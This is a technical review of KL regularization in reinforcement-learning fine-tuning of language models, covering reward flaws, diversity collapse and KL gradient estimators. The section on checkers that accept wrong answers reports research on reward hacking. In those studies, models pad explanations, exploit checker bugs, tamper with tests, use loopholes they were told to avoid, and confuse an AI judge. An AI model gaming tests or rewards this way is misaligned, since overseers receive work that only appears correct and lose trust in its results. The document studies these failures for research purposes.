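| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
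| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The collapse at β = 0.005 is large, but the same β does not impose an equally strong penalty in both methods. χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, and at the same β its policy stayed much closer to the reference. With each method at its best setting, the difference is 0.7 points, well within the standard errors. In this experiment, the chi-squared penalty made the method far less sensitive to a badly chosen β or too much training, but did not clearly produce a better model.

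The guarantee also concerns responses on which the learner has no data. In RLVR, a program scores every response the model produces, so the learner does not lack this data. Any harm must come from the program or the choice of problems.

### Long runs with a correct checker

The choice of training problems can be enough to make a reward flawed. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO on DAPO's 17,000 mathematics problems. The model's score on AIME 2024 peaked at 37.1% after 140 steps and then fell, while the training reward kept rising. To test whether a KL penalty would prevent the fall, they restarted from the peak checkpoint, used it as the reference, and tried four coefficients.

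At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At β = 1, the score stopped improving but did not decline. A second KL estimator gave the same pattern. Using the original base model as the reference led to rapid deterioration.

The closed form makes the failure at small β less surprising. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy solves nearly every training problem that the reference sometimes solves, so the penalty still allows a lot of overfitting. Huang, Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the reverse KL's insensitivity to dropped responses, which lets a policy rely on a few shortcuts that work on the training problems. In their measurements, raising β cut the reverse KL sharply but reduced the forward KL much less, which fits this account.

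Their remedy, ARMOR, drops the penalty but still uses the reference. Each group of 16 responses includes one correct response sampled from the reference, and the clipped ratio compares mixtures of each policy and the reference instead of the policies alone. After 200 more steps, the AIME 2024 score was 43.0%. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the same method raised the score from 37.0% to 48.1%. Sampling takes about a quarter more compute.

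These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the team chose the checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores. The AIME 2025 gains of 2.9 and 6.4 points are a better measure. The comparison of KL coefficients covers only one model and tests no values between 0.1 and 1, where a useful one might lie.

The decline involves a flawed reward, even though the same kind of check marks the training and test answers and the paper distinguishes the decline from reward hacking. The true goal is skill at mathematics in general, and the average score on 17,000 problems is an imperfect measure of that, so even a perfect checker doesn't make measured reward equal to true reward. On this evidence, however, the KL term is not the right protection, because it either failed to stop the decline or stopped the progress too.

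### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Many checkers also misjudge individual answers. The claim that training with a checker needs no KL protection is strongest for problems like DAPO's, where a program compares an integer with the known solution. Even there, the program checks only the final answer and may reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach it. Code is harder to check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiers for mathematics and code as exact, but it also cites Rajan's finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, accept an incorrect patch.

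Their own experiment measures what happens when a model is trained on a reward with such errors. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain the decisions of access-control rules, a task for which a program can compute exactly which reasons matter. Training on the exact score raised it from 0.73 to an average of 0.87 over two runs. The team then trained on a laxer check, which tested only whether the cited reasons were enough to determine the decision. The laxer score reached 0.94, while the exact score fell to 0.67. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. The harm recurred in all ten replication runs, though its size varied.

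Similar failures occur in more familiar settings. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) planted realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, tool calls and code. Simple search and reinforcement learning exploited the bugs, producing outputs with high reward but low correctness. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model could earn reward either by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with its tests. When the fine-tuning data contained even a small amount of cheating, reinforcement learning amplified it, and the model also cheated on other coding problems.

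So some checkable rewards do need protection, and we can calculate from the closed form how much a KL penalty offers. Suppose that in the earlier example with three answers, C is wrong but the checker accepts it by mistake. B and C now have the same measured reward, so the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's 9-to-1 ratio between them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that this holds for equally rewarded responses in general. At β = 0.1, the policy is right almost 90% of the time and exploits the bug almost 10% of the time. Without the penalty, a policy that exploits the bug every time is also optimal.

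This protection is limited. A stronger penalty doesn't improve the ratio of cheating to correct answers. At β = 1 the bug's share falls to 2.3%, but the share of correct answers also falls, to 21%. The protection also depends on the reference. If the reference cheats more often than it solves the problem, so does the optimal policy, and a reference fine-tuned on data that includes cheating, as in *Countdown-Code*, gives weaker protection.

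Real training may not preserve the ratio. *Wrong the Same Way* found that models exploited a flaw more when it worked across many prompts, and that giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. When prompts share a model's weights, exploits on one prompt can therefore reinforce exploits on others, which a single-prompt calculation misses. In small simulated problems, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that the outcome also depended on the initial share of exploits. Correctness improved when that share was 0.1, improved and then declined at 0.3, and declined throughout at 0.5.

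The most direct test of the penalty is a June 2026 study by a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The team trained open models on coding problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time, in environments with known loopholes that the prompt described and asked the models not to use. The models learned to exploit the tests both with and without a KL penalty. With the coefficient of 0.02 that the team used, the closed form allows the odds of an accepted answer to grow by a factor of at least e⁵⁰, and honest solutions were too rare to outweigh the exploits. The team also reports preliminary evidence that a KL penalty can make a model's written reasoning less faithful to its behavior. The environments were artificial and had three fixed loopholes, so the results do not rule out that a penalty helps where exploits are rare and honest solutions are common.

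Repairing a faulty checker is sometimes an alternative to keeping the KL term as protection, but engineers can repair only the faults they notice, and better checkers still make mistakes. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, reports one successful repair. An agent in training had learned to put strings of complicated code into its actions, which confused the language model that judged them, and adding a check on style stopped the exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak grader, which agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgments, with a stronger one that agreed on 92%. Training against the stronger grader reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. The argument from perfect checking therefore does not justify recipes such as UloRL, which drop the KL term but use a language model as judge.

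KL may still be unnecessary, because other methods can also protect against a flawed reward. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective. This steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy greatly changes the measured reward and where, they argue, exploits often lie. In one experiment, a small model learned grade-school mathematics from a language-model judge that had the correct answers. Without the new term, the true reward collapsed as the gradient grew, and adding the term prevented the collapse. They report that the term also beat a KL penalty in RLHF, and that with rule-based mathematics rewards it kept the model from concentrating on the points for format. Their proof assumes continuous actions instead of text, and it does not rule out exploits in broad, flat regions of the reward.

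## The KL term as a way to keep abilities and variety of answers

A reward with no errors can still leave out much of what people want from a model. A program that checks mathematics measures whether the final answer is right, but not whether the text is readable, whether the model can still write code, or whether it can solve the problem in more than one way. On this view, the reference model stands in for everything the reward omits, and the KL term brings those qualities into the objective. Ziegler and colleagues already used the penalty this way to keep stylized stories coherent. The argument holds even when the reward has no errors, so it applies to RLVR as much as to RLHF.

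### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave this view a theoretical form. Maximizing reward alone favors a policy that always gives the single top-scoring response, which they call *distribution collapse*. This can happen even with good exploration and an accurate reward. They argue that nobody would want a language model that generated only the best text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They concede that a user who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one. A full distribution is still useful then, because it indicates how uncertain the model is and because methods that sample several answers and combine them often beat the most likely output.

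The closed-form optimum can be read as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and their normalized product π* is the posterior. Training then approximates the posterior, so a bad result can occur because the target distribution was wrong or because training did not get close to it.

Korbak and colleagues also argue from empirical results that matching a distribution accounts for the success of RLHF. Training on reward without a KL term made models degenerate, while a method that matches a target distribution without maximizing any reward did about as well as KL-regularized training. DAPO and its successors have since weakened the claim that models degenerate without a KL term, although their benchmark scores measure accuracy far more than fluency or variety.

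The Bayesian reading gives little guidance on how to choose β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. In RLVR, one could set β from the checker's reliability. If an accepted answer is 99 times as likely to be truly correct as a rejected one, then exp(1/β) should be 99, which makes β about 0.22. R1's coefficient of 0.001 is so small that using it amounts to assuming the checker is infallible. The posterior is then almost exactly the filtered model, the reference conditioned on acceptance, which keeps all the reference's variety among accepted answers.

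### The price of losing variety

A policy can be far less varied than the filtered model and still score almost as well on the objective. In the example with three answers, always giving B scores only 0.105β lower. In general, a policy that keeps only a share s of the reference's correct responses, in their original proportions, scores β log(1/s) below the filtered model. The table applies this formula to larger losses. Its last row assumes a response of 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token under the reference.

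| What the policy keeps | Cost | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer B, 90% of correct responses | 0.105β | 0.0105 | 0.0001 |
| One of ten equally common methods | 2.30β | 0.230 | 0.0023 |
| A method used once in a thousand correct responses | 6.91β | 0.691 | 0.0069 |
| One exact text | about 500β | 50 | 0.5 |

At β = 0.001, the KL penalty for abandoning nine methods out of ten lowers the objective by as much as losing a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy would. If the policy recites one memorized text, the penalty is as large as the loss from being wrong half the time. A small penalty therefore protects variety of wording much better than variety of method, because a method is a large group of responses, and the policy can drop one group while varying its words freely within another.

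### When the best policy is itself narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, go further and argue that the exact optimum is often narrow. They compare two responses under π*. The closed form gives

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

If the reference gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the higher-reward response is e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³, times as likely under the optimal policy. Gaps this small arise whenever a reward includes extras such as a format bonus or a length penalty.

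When one response has the higher reward and another has the higher reference probability, β determines which is more likely under π*. Suppose a grader gives C a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.9, while B is nine times as likely as C under the reference. The two are equally likely under π* when β = 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. B is more likely when β is above this value, and C when it is below. At β = 0.001, B has practically disappeared, although its reward is nearly as high. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed a switch of this kind in a simulation, between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicted.

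The argument is weaker when correct answers have equal rewards, because the optimum keeps the reference's probability ratios between them at every β. It is narrow among correct answers only if the reference was. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward response has high probability. A 9 to 1 ratio between B and C is a poor result by that standard, but it is the right one if the goal is to preserve what the reference could do.

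Other papers draw different conclusions from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, because π* gives every response some probability if the reference does. This is true, but a response with probability 10⁻⁴³ will practically never be sampled. *SAGE* (2026) describes the reverse KL as suppressing rare correct reasoning even when it earns reward. In the exact optimum, such reasoning becomes more common. At β = 0.1, the rare answer C rises from 1% to almost 10%, though it stays rare relative to B.

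GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward to make the optimum broader. Their method, MARA, picks the good response z that is most likely under the reference and gives every other good response y the reward r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)). The added term exactly offsets the difference in reference probability, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the original example, C's reward rises from 1 to 1.22 at β = 0.1.

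In one test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and earned full reward for either number in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties of 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run ended up giving only one number, usually the 1 that the base model preferred. Many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often.

In the ordinary runs, training seems to have missed the objective's optimum, and the algorithm is a likely reason. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the exact optimum would have kept the base model's ratio between them instead of shifting towards 2. The failure of these runs therefore does not support the claim, made in the abstract of the conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that the objective causes diversity collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

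### Why training collapses when the optimum does not

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyze how reasoning strategies change as β goes to zero. In their model, a policy first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then produces an answer. They prove that, with a vanishing but positive β, training on a prompt removes the invalid strategies and leaves the valid ones in their original ratios. They add, in a single sentence, that without the KL term the policy collapses onto the valid strategies with the largest initial probability.

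A calculation with the three answers shows how this collapse happens. If each answer has one adjustable score and training follows the exact gradient of plain reward, each score changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average is 0.1 at the start, so B's score rises at a rate of 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 and C's at 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. B pulls ahead simply because it is more common. When the error rate has fallen from 90% to 1%, C's share of the correct answers has dropped from 10% to about 0.4%, and each further hundredfold drop in the error rate cuts that share roughly tenfold. The collapse depends on the update rule, since the exact reweighting that Qu and colleagues analyze would have kept the ratio of B to C at 9 to 1 without a penalty.

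Adding a penalty with β = 0.001 hardly changes this path. Once the wrong answer is gone, the penalty pushes C back up, but its force on C's score is only about 0.000014, about 6,000 times weaker than the force that first raised B. The policy would eventually return to 9 to 1, but long after any real run had ended. The proof by Cheng and colleagues describes this eventual state, because it lets training converge at a fixed β before β shrinks. A run of ordinary length with a tiny β may look much more like a run with no penalty.

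Sampling makes the loss of variety worse. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulated a policy over 300 responses with two groups of correct ones. Even when the groups began with equal probability, chance differences in which responses were sampled made their probabilities diverge, generally faster with smaller samples. In 900 runs with β at 0.01 or 0.05, some of which began with unequal groups, 92.4% reached a point where one group's expected number of samples per batch was below one. Only 2.6% of those recovered within the next 200 updates, although the exact optimum would have kept both groups above that threshold in every setting. A weak penalty has little time to act in 200 updates, but in the median run that group's probability was still heading towards zero.

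Dymetman argues that a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, so training may also miss the optimum. He predicts qualitatively that this will cause collapse at small β.

Cheng and colleagues also measured variety in a real model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which they trained on 48,000 mathematics problems. They used a language model to sort its solutions into distinct routes. Across 240 questions, the average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses took a route absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

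Models that used fewer solution routes did not always solve fewer problems. Training usually raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered Pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. The proposed explanation is that Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems with success rates near one in a thousand, where training can strengthen a rare valid strategy or eliminate it. The experiments varied the model and the training data but not the KL penalty, so they show how variety changes during training but do not isolate the effect of β.

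### Other divergences and replay

Once a policy has almost stopped giving an answer, the reverse KL barely pushes that answer's score back up, but the forward KL still does. In the three-answer example, the forward KL's push on each score is β(π_ref − π), which for C stays close to 0.01β however rare C becomes. It also pushes up the wrong answer's score by about 0.9β, because the reference usually gives that answer.

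Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, avoid this side effect by dividing the training problems into two groups. On problems that the initial model nearly always solves, they apply a penalty based on either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. This penalty uses correct answers sampled from the initial model before training. On harder problems they apply no penalty. The method doesn't need a reference model in memory during training, which removes the main practical objection to a KL term.

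Li, Zhou and colleagues report that training with the reverse KL and training with no KL both lowered Pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. These models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. Their new method outperformed GRPO both on one attempt and on several, in experiments on mathematics and database queries with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

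Switching from reverse to forward KL is not enough by itself to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues found that ordinary forward-KL penalties also lost variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a bound that partly explains this. If one strategy's reward exceeds every other's by at least Δ, the other strategies together get at most β/Δ of the probability at the forward-KL optimum, which is 1% when β = 0.001 and Δ = 0.1. They would get far less under reverse KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues' better results may come as much from replaying correct answers as from the choice of divergence.

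Li, Galhotra and Cardie replay the answers directly instead of introducing a new divergence. They collect varied correct solutions from the base model and train on a solution only when the current policy has become less likely than the base model to produce it. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a half-billion-parameter model.

| Method | One attempt (%) | Eight attempts (%) |
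|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.9 | 44.2 |
| GRPO | 24.8 | 45.4 |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues' method | 24.0 | 45.1 |
| Selective replay | 24.9 | 46.9 |

GRPO did not reduce the eight-attempt score here, and replay improved on it by only 1.5 points. Eight attempts may be too few to reveal the loss of rare solutions, which Cheng and colleagues saw at 1,024 attempts.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the reward term instead. It attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward. A KL term can counteract this pressure if engineers tune it carefully, but it cannot remove it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that outcomes no longer gain an advantage from already being common. A KL term can then serve only to keep the policy near the reference.

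### General abilities with and without the penalty

It is harder for a KL penalty to preserve general abilities than variety among answers to the same prompt, because general abilities include behavior on prompts that training never uses. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO computes its KL term only on prompts from the current task. The term can therefore prevent forgetting only if these prompts are close enough to those from earlier tasks.

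The theory of Cheng and colleagues shows how a skill can disappear despite the KL term. Suppose algebra works on two training prompts and geometry on only one of them. A third prompt, absent from training, resembles both equally, with an overlap of one half in their measure. Training multiplies the odds of algebra over geometry on the third prompt by about e^(0.5/β), which is 148 at β = 0.1 and about 10²¹⁷ at β = 0.001. If only geometry works on the third prompt, the model has lost the ability to solve it. A larger β reduces this effect, although it does not change the ratio between equally rewarded answers on a training prompt. The numbers are illustrative because the theory assumes fixed features and no overlap among training prompts.

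In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the KL penalty on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text. They trained it with GRPO on 20,000 problems, with and without the penalty, and measured its accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with pictures. The last row shows their own method, which weakens the penalty on correct responses to problems the model usually gets wrong.

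| Training | MathVista overall | Textbook questions | Arithmetic | Statistics | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 60.1 | 51.0 | 73.8 | 47.5 |
| GRPO without KL | 64.1 | 58.9 | 61.8 | 78.1 | 54.7 |
| GRPO with KL | 60.5 | 58.2 | 61.7 | 69.4 | 55.3 |
| GRPO with KL eased on hard problems | 66.1 | 65.2 | 60.9 | 80.1 | 54.2 |

On MathVerse, a second benchmark of visual mathematics, the model scored 38.9 without the penalty and 37.5 with it. On general benchmarks the order reversed, and the penalized model did consistently better. Its scores also fluctuated less during training. The unpenalized run improved faster at first and then declined, while the penalized run kept improving slowly. (One sentence in the paper attributes the decline to the penalized run, but the surrounding argument and a later section make clear that it was the other.)

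These results support the view that the penalty preserves general ability but weakens reasoning somewhat, though the evidence is limited. Hong and colleagues do not state β. Among the four categories in the table, the penalty made a large difference only in statistics, where the penalized model scored below the untrained one. That is odd, because the penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point. The 66.1 for their own method is its peak during training. If the other rows are peaks too, the table makes the unpenalized run look better than it would have later, since its performance declined. The success of easing the penalty on hard problems suggests that the penalty weakens reasoning mainly on those problems, where good answers are furthest from what the reference would produce.

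*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares three strengths of KL penalty in mathematical reinforcement learning with mixing a small amount of general text into training. Adding the text brought the model's prediction loss on general material below the base model's, without the large drop in mathematics performance that came with KL regularization. Mixtures with at least 0.5% text also gave better results than any of the penalties on SciQ, a set of science questions. The penalties did better on coding, where weaker ones gave higher accuracy and the strongest gave the best coverage over repeated attempts of any setting tested.

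Engineers can also apply the KL penalty only to prompts that use the skills they want to keep. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and then on chat. During the chat stage, the KL term covered only stored mathematics prompts. The reverse KL worked best at β = 0.001 and the forward KL at β = 1. Larger or smaller values tended either to limit gains in chat or to weaken mathematics ability. The smallest reverse-KL coefficient tested was 0.001, so the best value could be lower.

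In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a single model had to act as an agent and follow instructions for evaluating and refining its own actions. Training gradually eroded its ability to follow those instructions, and eventually the score in every run collapsed to zero. Penalizing divergence from the initial model on the evaluation and refinement steps prevented the collapse and allowed longer training. This is strong evidence that a KL term can preserve an ability, although here the term applied directly to the outputs that were at risk.

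### Reconciling the results

Hong and colleagues found that a KL penalty helped on benchmarks outside reasoning, while Li, Zhou and colleagues found that a reverse KL penalty did worse than no penalty outside the training domain. The training prompts could explain the disagreement. Hong and colleagues trained on general visual tasks as well as mathematics, so their penalty acted on prompts similar to those in the general benchmarks. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained on narrower material, where the penalty should give little protection by the argument in *RL Forgets!*. The two teams also used different measures, and a model can keep its accuracy on single answers while losing the rare solutions that raise Pass@k.

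Differences in penalty strength could explain the conflicting results on coverage. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, the strongest penalty gave the best coding coverage, whereas Li, Zhou and colleagues saw coverage fall under the reverse KL. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to a reference that still has many ways of answering, while the results at β = 0.001 suggest that a weak one allows nearly the same collapse as no penalty. But comparing the coefficients directly is unreliable because the recipes scale their rewards differently.

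Run length also matters, because Hong and colleagues' unpenalized model was ahead for most of training, and a shorter experiment would have found only a benefit from removing the term. The starting model can matter just as much. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, one improved and the other got worse on many other tasks. Forgetting can also be mild without a penalty, because *RL's Razor* (2025) found that training on a model's own samples tends to keep the model close to where it started.

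## Whether the penalty in the code optimizes the objective in the theory

Experiments that train with and without a KL penalty test the regularized objective only if the penalty in the training software has the same gradient as β KL(π‖π_ref). In many implementations, the gradients differ. *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, describes GRPO's KL term as an unbiased estimator added directly to the loss. The estimator equals the divergence on average, but its average gradient does not equal the divergence's gradient.

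### Two estimators and two places to put them

Training software estimates the divergence from the policy's own responses, and the two most common estimators are

k1(y) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ),

k3(y) = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 − log( π_ref(y)/π(y) ).

The average of k1 over the policy's responses is the KL divergence by definition. The estimator k3, which John Schulman proposed in a blog post, adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1. This term averages zero because the reference's probabilities sum to one. It also tends to be low when k1 is high, so it cancels much of the noise. Suppose training on the prompt with three answers has lowered the probability of the wrong answer A from 90% to 50%, with B at 45% and C at 5%. Both estimators then average 0.51, but the standard deviation is 1.10 for k1 and 0.30 for k3.

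Either estimator can go in the reward, as k1 traditionally does in PPO, or in the loss, as k3 does in GRPO. The software treats an estimate in the reward as a constant, like the rest of the reward, but differentiates an estimate in the loss.

### How an unbiased estimate gets a biased gradient

Write the divergence as Σ_y π(y) k(y), where k is either estimator. A change in the model's weights changes both the estimate for each response and how often the policy gives that response. By the product rule, and because ∇π = π ∇log π,

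∇KL = E_π[ ∇k ] + E_π[ k ∇log π ].

Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so putting the penalty in the loss gives only the first term of the gradient. Putting it in the reward gives only the second, because the KL estimate is then treated as a constant.

For k1, the first term is E_π[∇log π] = Σ_y ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Using k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but does not, on average, pull the policy towards the reference. Using it in the reward gives the whole gradient of the reverse KL.

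For k3, the first term is

−Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π),

the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the term that was added to reduce noise. If that term is multiplied by λ, the estimate stays unbiased for every λ, but the strength of the penalty is multiplied by λ too.

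With k3 in the reward, the gradient is the reverse KL's gradient minus the forward KL's, and subtracting the forward KL's gradient pushes the policy away from the reference. The table assumes each answer has one adjustable score and shows the average push on answer A's score, in units of β. A positive number means the push moves A back towards its reference probability of 90%. B and C keep their 9 to 1 ratio.

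| Penalty | A at 50% | A at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (the true gradient) | +0.55 | +0.07 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | +0.40 | +0.89 |
| k3 in the reward | +0.15 | −0.82 |

The sign changes in the last row because k3 for A is 84.5 when the policy gives A only 1% of the time. At β = 0.05, this takes 4.2 off the reward whenever A appears, so training makes A even rarer. A happens to be wrong here, but a correct answer that had become equally rare would get the same penalty.

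When used in the loss, a third estimator, k2 = ½ k1², is the opposite of k3 in that its value is biased (it averages 0.73 in the example, where the true divergence is 0.51) but its gradient, k1 ∇log π, is correct on average. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends either k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines k3's value with k2's gradient, so the software reports an accurate divergence and trains on a correct gradient.

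These derivations treat a response as a single choice, but losses in practice sum per-token estimates. Tang and Munos show that this omits each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens. If an opening phrase leads the model into text that the reference would almost never write, a token-level loss penalizes the later text but not the choice of opening. Even k2 then gives only part of the gradient. With k3, the gradient at each token is that of the forward KL divergence, but it is taken at partial responses that the trained policy wrote, so the total is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. Putting k1 in the reward avoids the problem if each token's penalty includes the log-ratios of all later tokens.

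### The policy that GRPO's penalty aims for

If each answer is a single token, perfect training with k3 in the loss leads to the forward-KL optimum, which at β = 0.1 still gives the wrong answer about 9% of the time. Its regularized value is 0.730, compared with 0.770 for π* and 0.759 for always answering B. The shortfall of 0.039 relative to π* does not shrink with more data and adds up to about 39,000 over a million rounds, so the logarithmic regret bounds for the reverse KL cannot apply to this implementation.

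Tang and Munos confirmed the change of target in a simulated problem with 100 options, where training with k3 in the loss approached the forward-KL optimum instead of π*. But when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics at β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and a correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. They suggest that the policy had stayed close enough to the reference for the forward and reverse KL to be nearly equal. When they instead trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a much larger distance, k3 in the loss barely reduced the reverse KL, while token-level training with the correct gradient reduced it steadily.

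Liu and colleagues show how the two penalties differ when the policy is far from the reference by comparing the coefficient of ∇log π for a sampled response. The coefficient is log(π/π_ref) for the true gradient and 1 − π_ref/π for k3 in the loss. For a response that has become 100 times as likely as under the reference, the coefficients are 4.6 and 0.99, so k3 restrains it much less. For a response that has become 100 times less likely, they are −4.6 and −99, so k3 pushes its probability back up much more strongly.

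The large negative values also make the forward KL's protection of rare answers unreliable. If C's probability has fallen from 1% to one in a million, k3 in the loss exerts the same average push on C as a forward KL would, but the whole push comes from one draw in a million, weighted by about 10,000. A run gets no such push until it draws C, and then it gets a sudden jump. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports such spikes when k3 is applied to whole sequences and stable training with k2.

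### Training runs with each implementation

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the four ways of placing k1 or k3 in the reward or the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In these runs, every update used responses from the current policy, and the reference was always the starting model.

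| Penalty | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

Llama was unstable with k1 in the loss at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper's text and a figure caption give conflicting results for 0.1. Stable runs performed much like runs with no penalty, as expected when the penalty's average gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues also found k1 in the loss almost indistinguishable from no KL term in a 1.5-billion-parameter model at β = 0.5. The added noise is therefore not always harmful, but it has no benefit to justify the risk.

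Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable versions. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by an average of 6.21% on two mathematics benchmarks and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. These gains are relative, so a 19.06% gain would raise a score of 40% to about 48%. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%). A correct gradient seems to help, but these results do not show that it helps mainly outside the training domain.

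An additional test makes the gradient a more likely cause than the choice of estimator. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, because each placement supplies one of the two terms in the product rule. Shah and colleagues tried this combination with Qwen at β = 0.1, and it performed better than k3 in the loss alone. The combination also performed better than k1 in the reward on the science questions, but not in mathematics.

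However, the same β does not restrain the policy equally in the two stable versions. Lower values of β gave higher scores with both, and the model with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference as measured by the forward KL. Part of its disadvantage could therefore come from a stronger restraint, and comparing the two versions at equal distances from the reference would show how much. The effect on variety is also unclear. Shah and colleagues found lower entropy with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, but Liu and colleagues found slightly higher entropy with k2 in the loss, which should have nearly the same gradient as k1 in the reward.

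In on-policy training, the KL penalty did not improve accuracy even when its gradient was corrected. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, and the run with no KL term scored higher than every run with a penalty (β = 0.1).

### Responses from an older policy

In most large runs, some responses come from an older version of the policy, π_old. The derivation above then fails, because it averages over the current policy's responses. With k1 in the loss, the average push on each score becomes β(π − π_old) instead of zero. If an answer had a probability of 50% under π_old and now has 60%, the penalty pushes it up further. The term thus amplifies any change since π_old, regardless of the reward or the reference.

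Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO weights its reward term by the ratio π_θ/π_old to correct for sampling from an old policy, but leaves this weight off the KL term. They correct this by multiplying k3 by the same ratio. This also removes the bias on fresh samples, where the ratio equals 1 but its gradient is ∇log π. Differentiating the product therefore adds the k3 ∇log π term that is missing when k3 is differentiated alone. This gives the correct gradient of the reverse KL at each token, but still omits the effect of a token on later ones. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens in the response, which makes the estimate very noisy for long responses.

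DeepSeek adopted the token-level correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which reports that the correction removes systematic errors and helps training converge stably. It also reports that the best strength of the penalty varies by domain and that, even with the corrected gradient, a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

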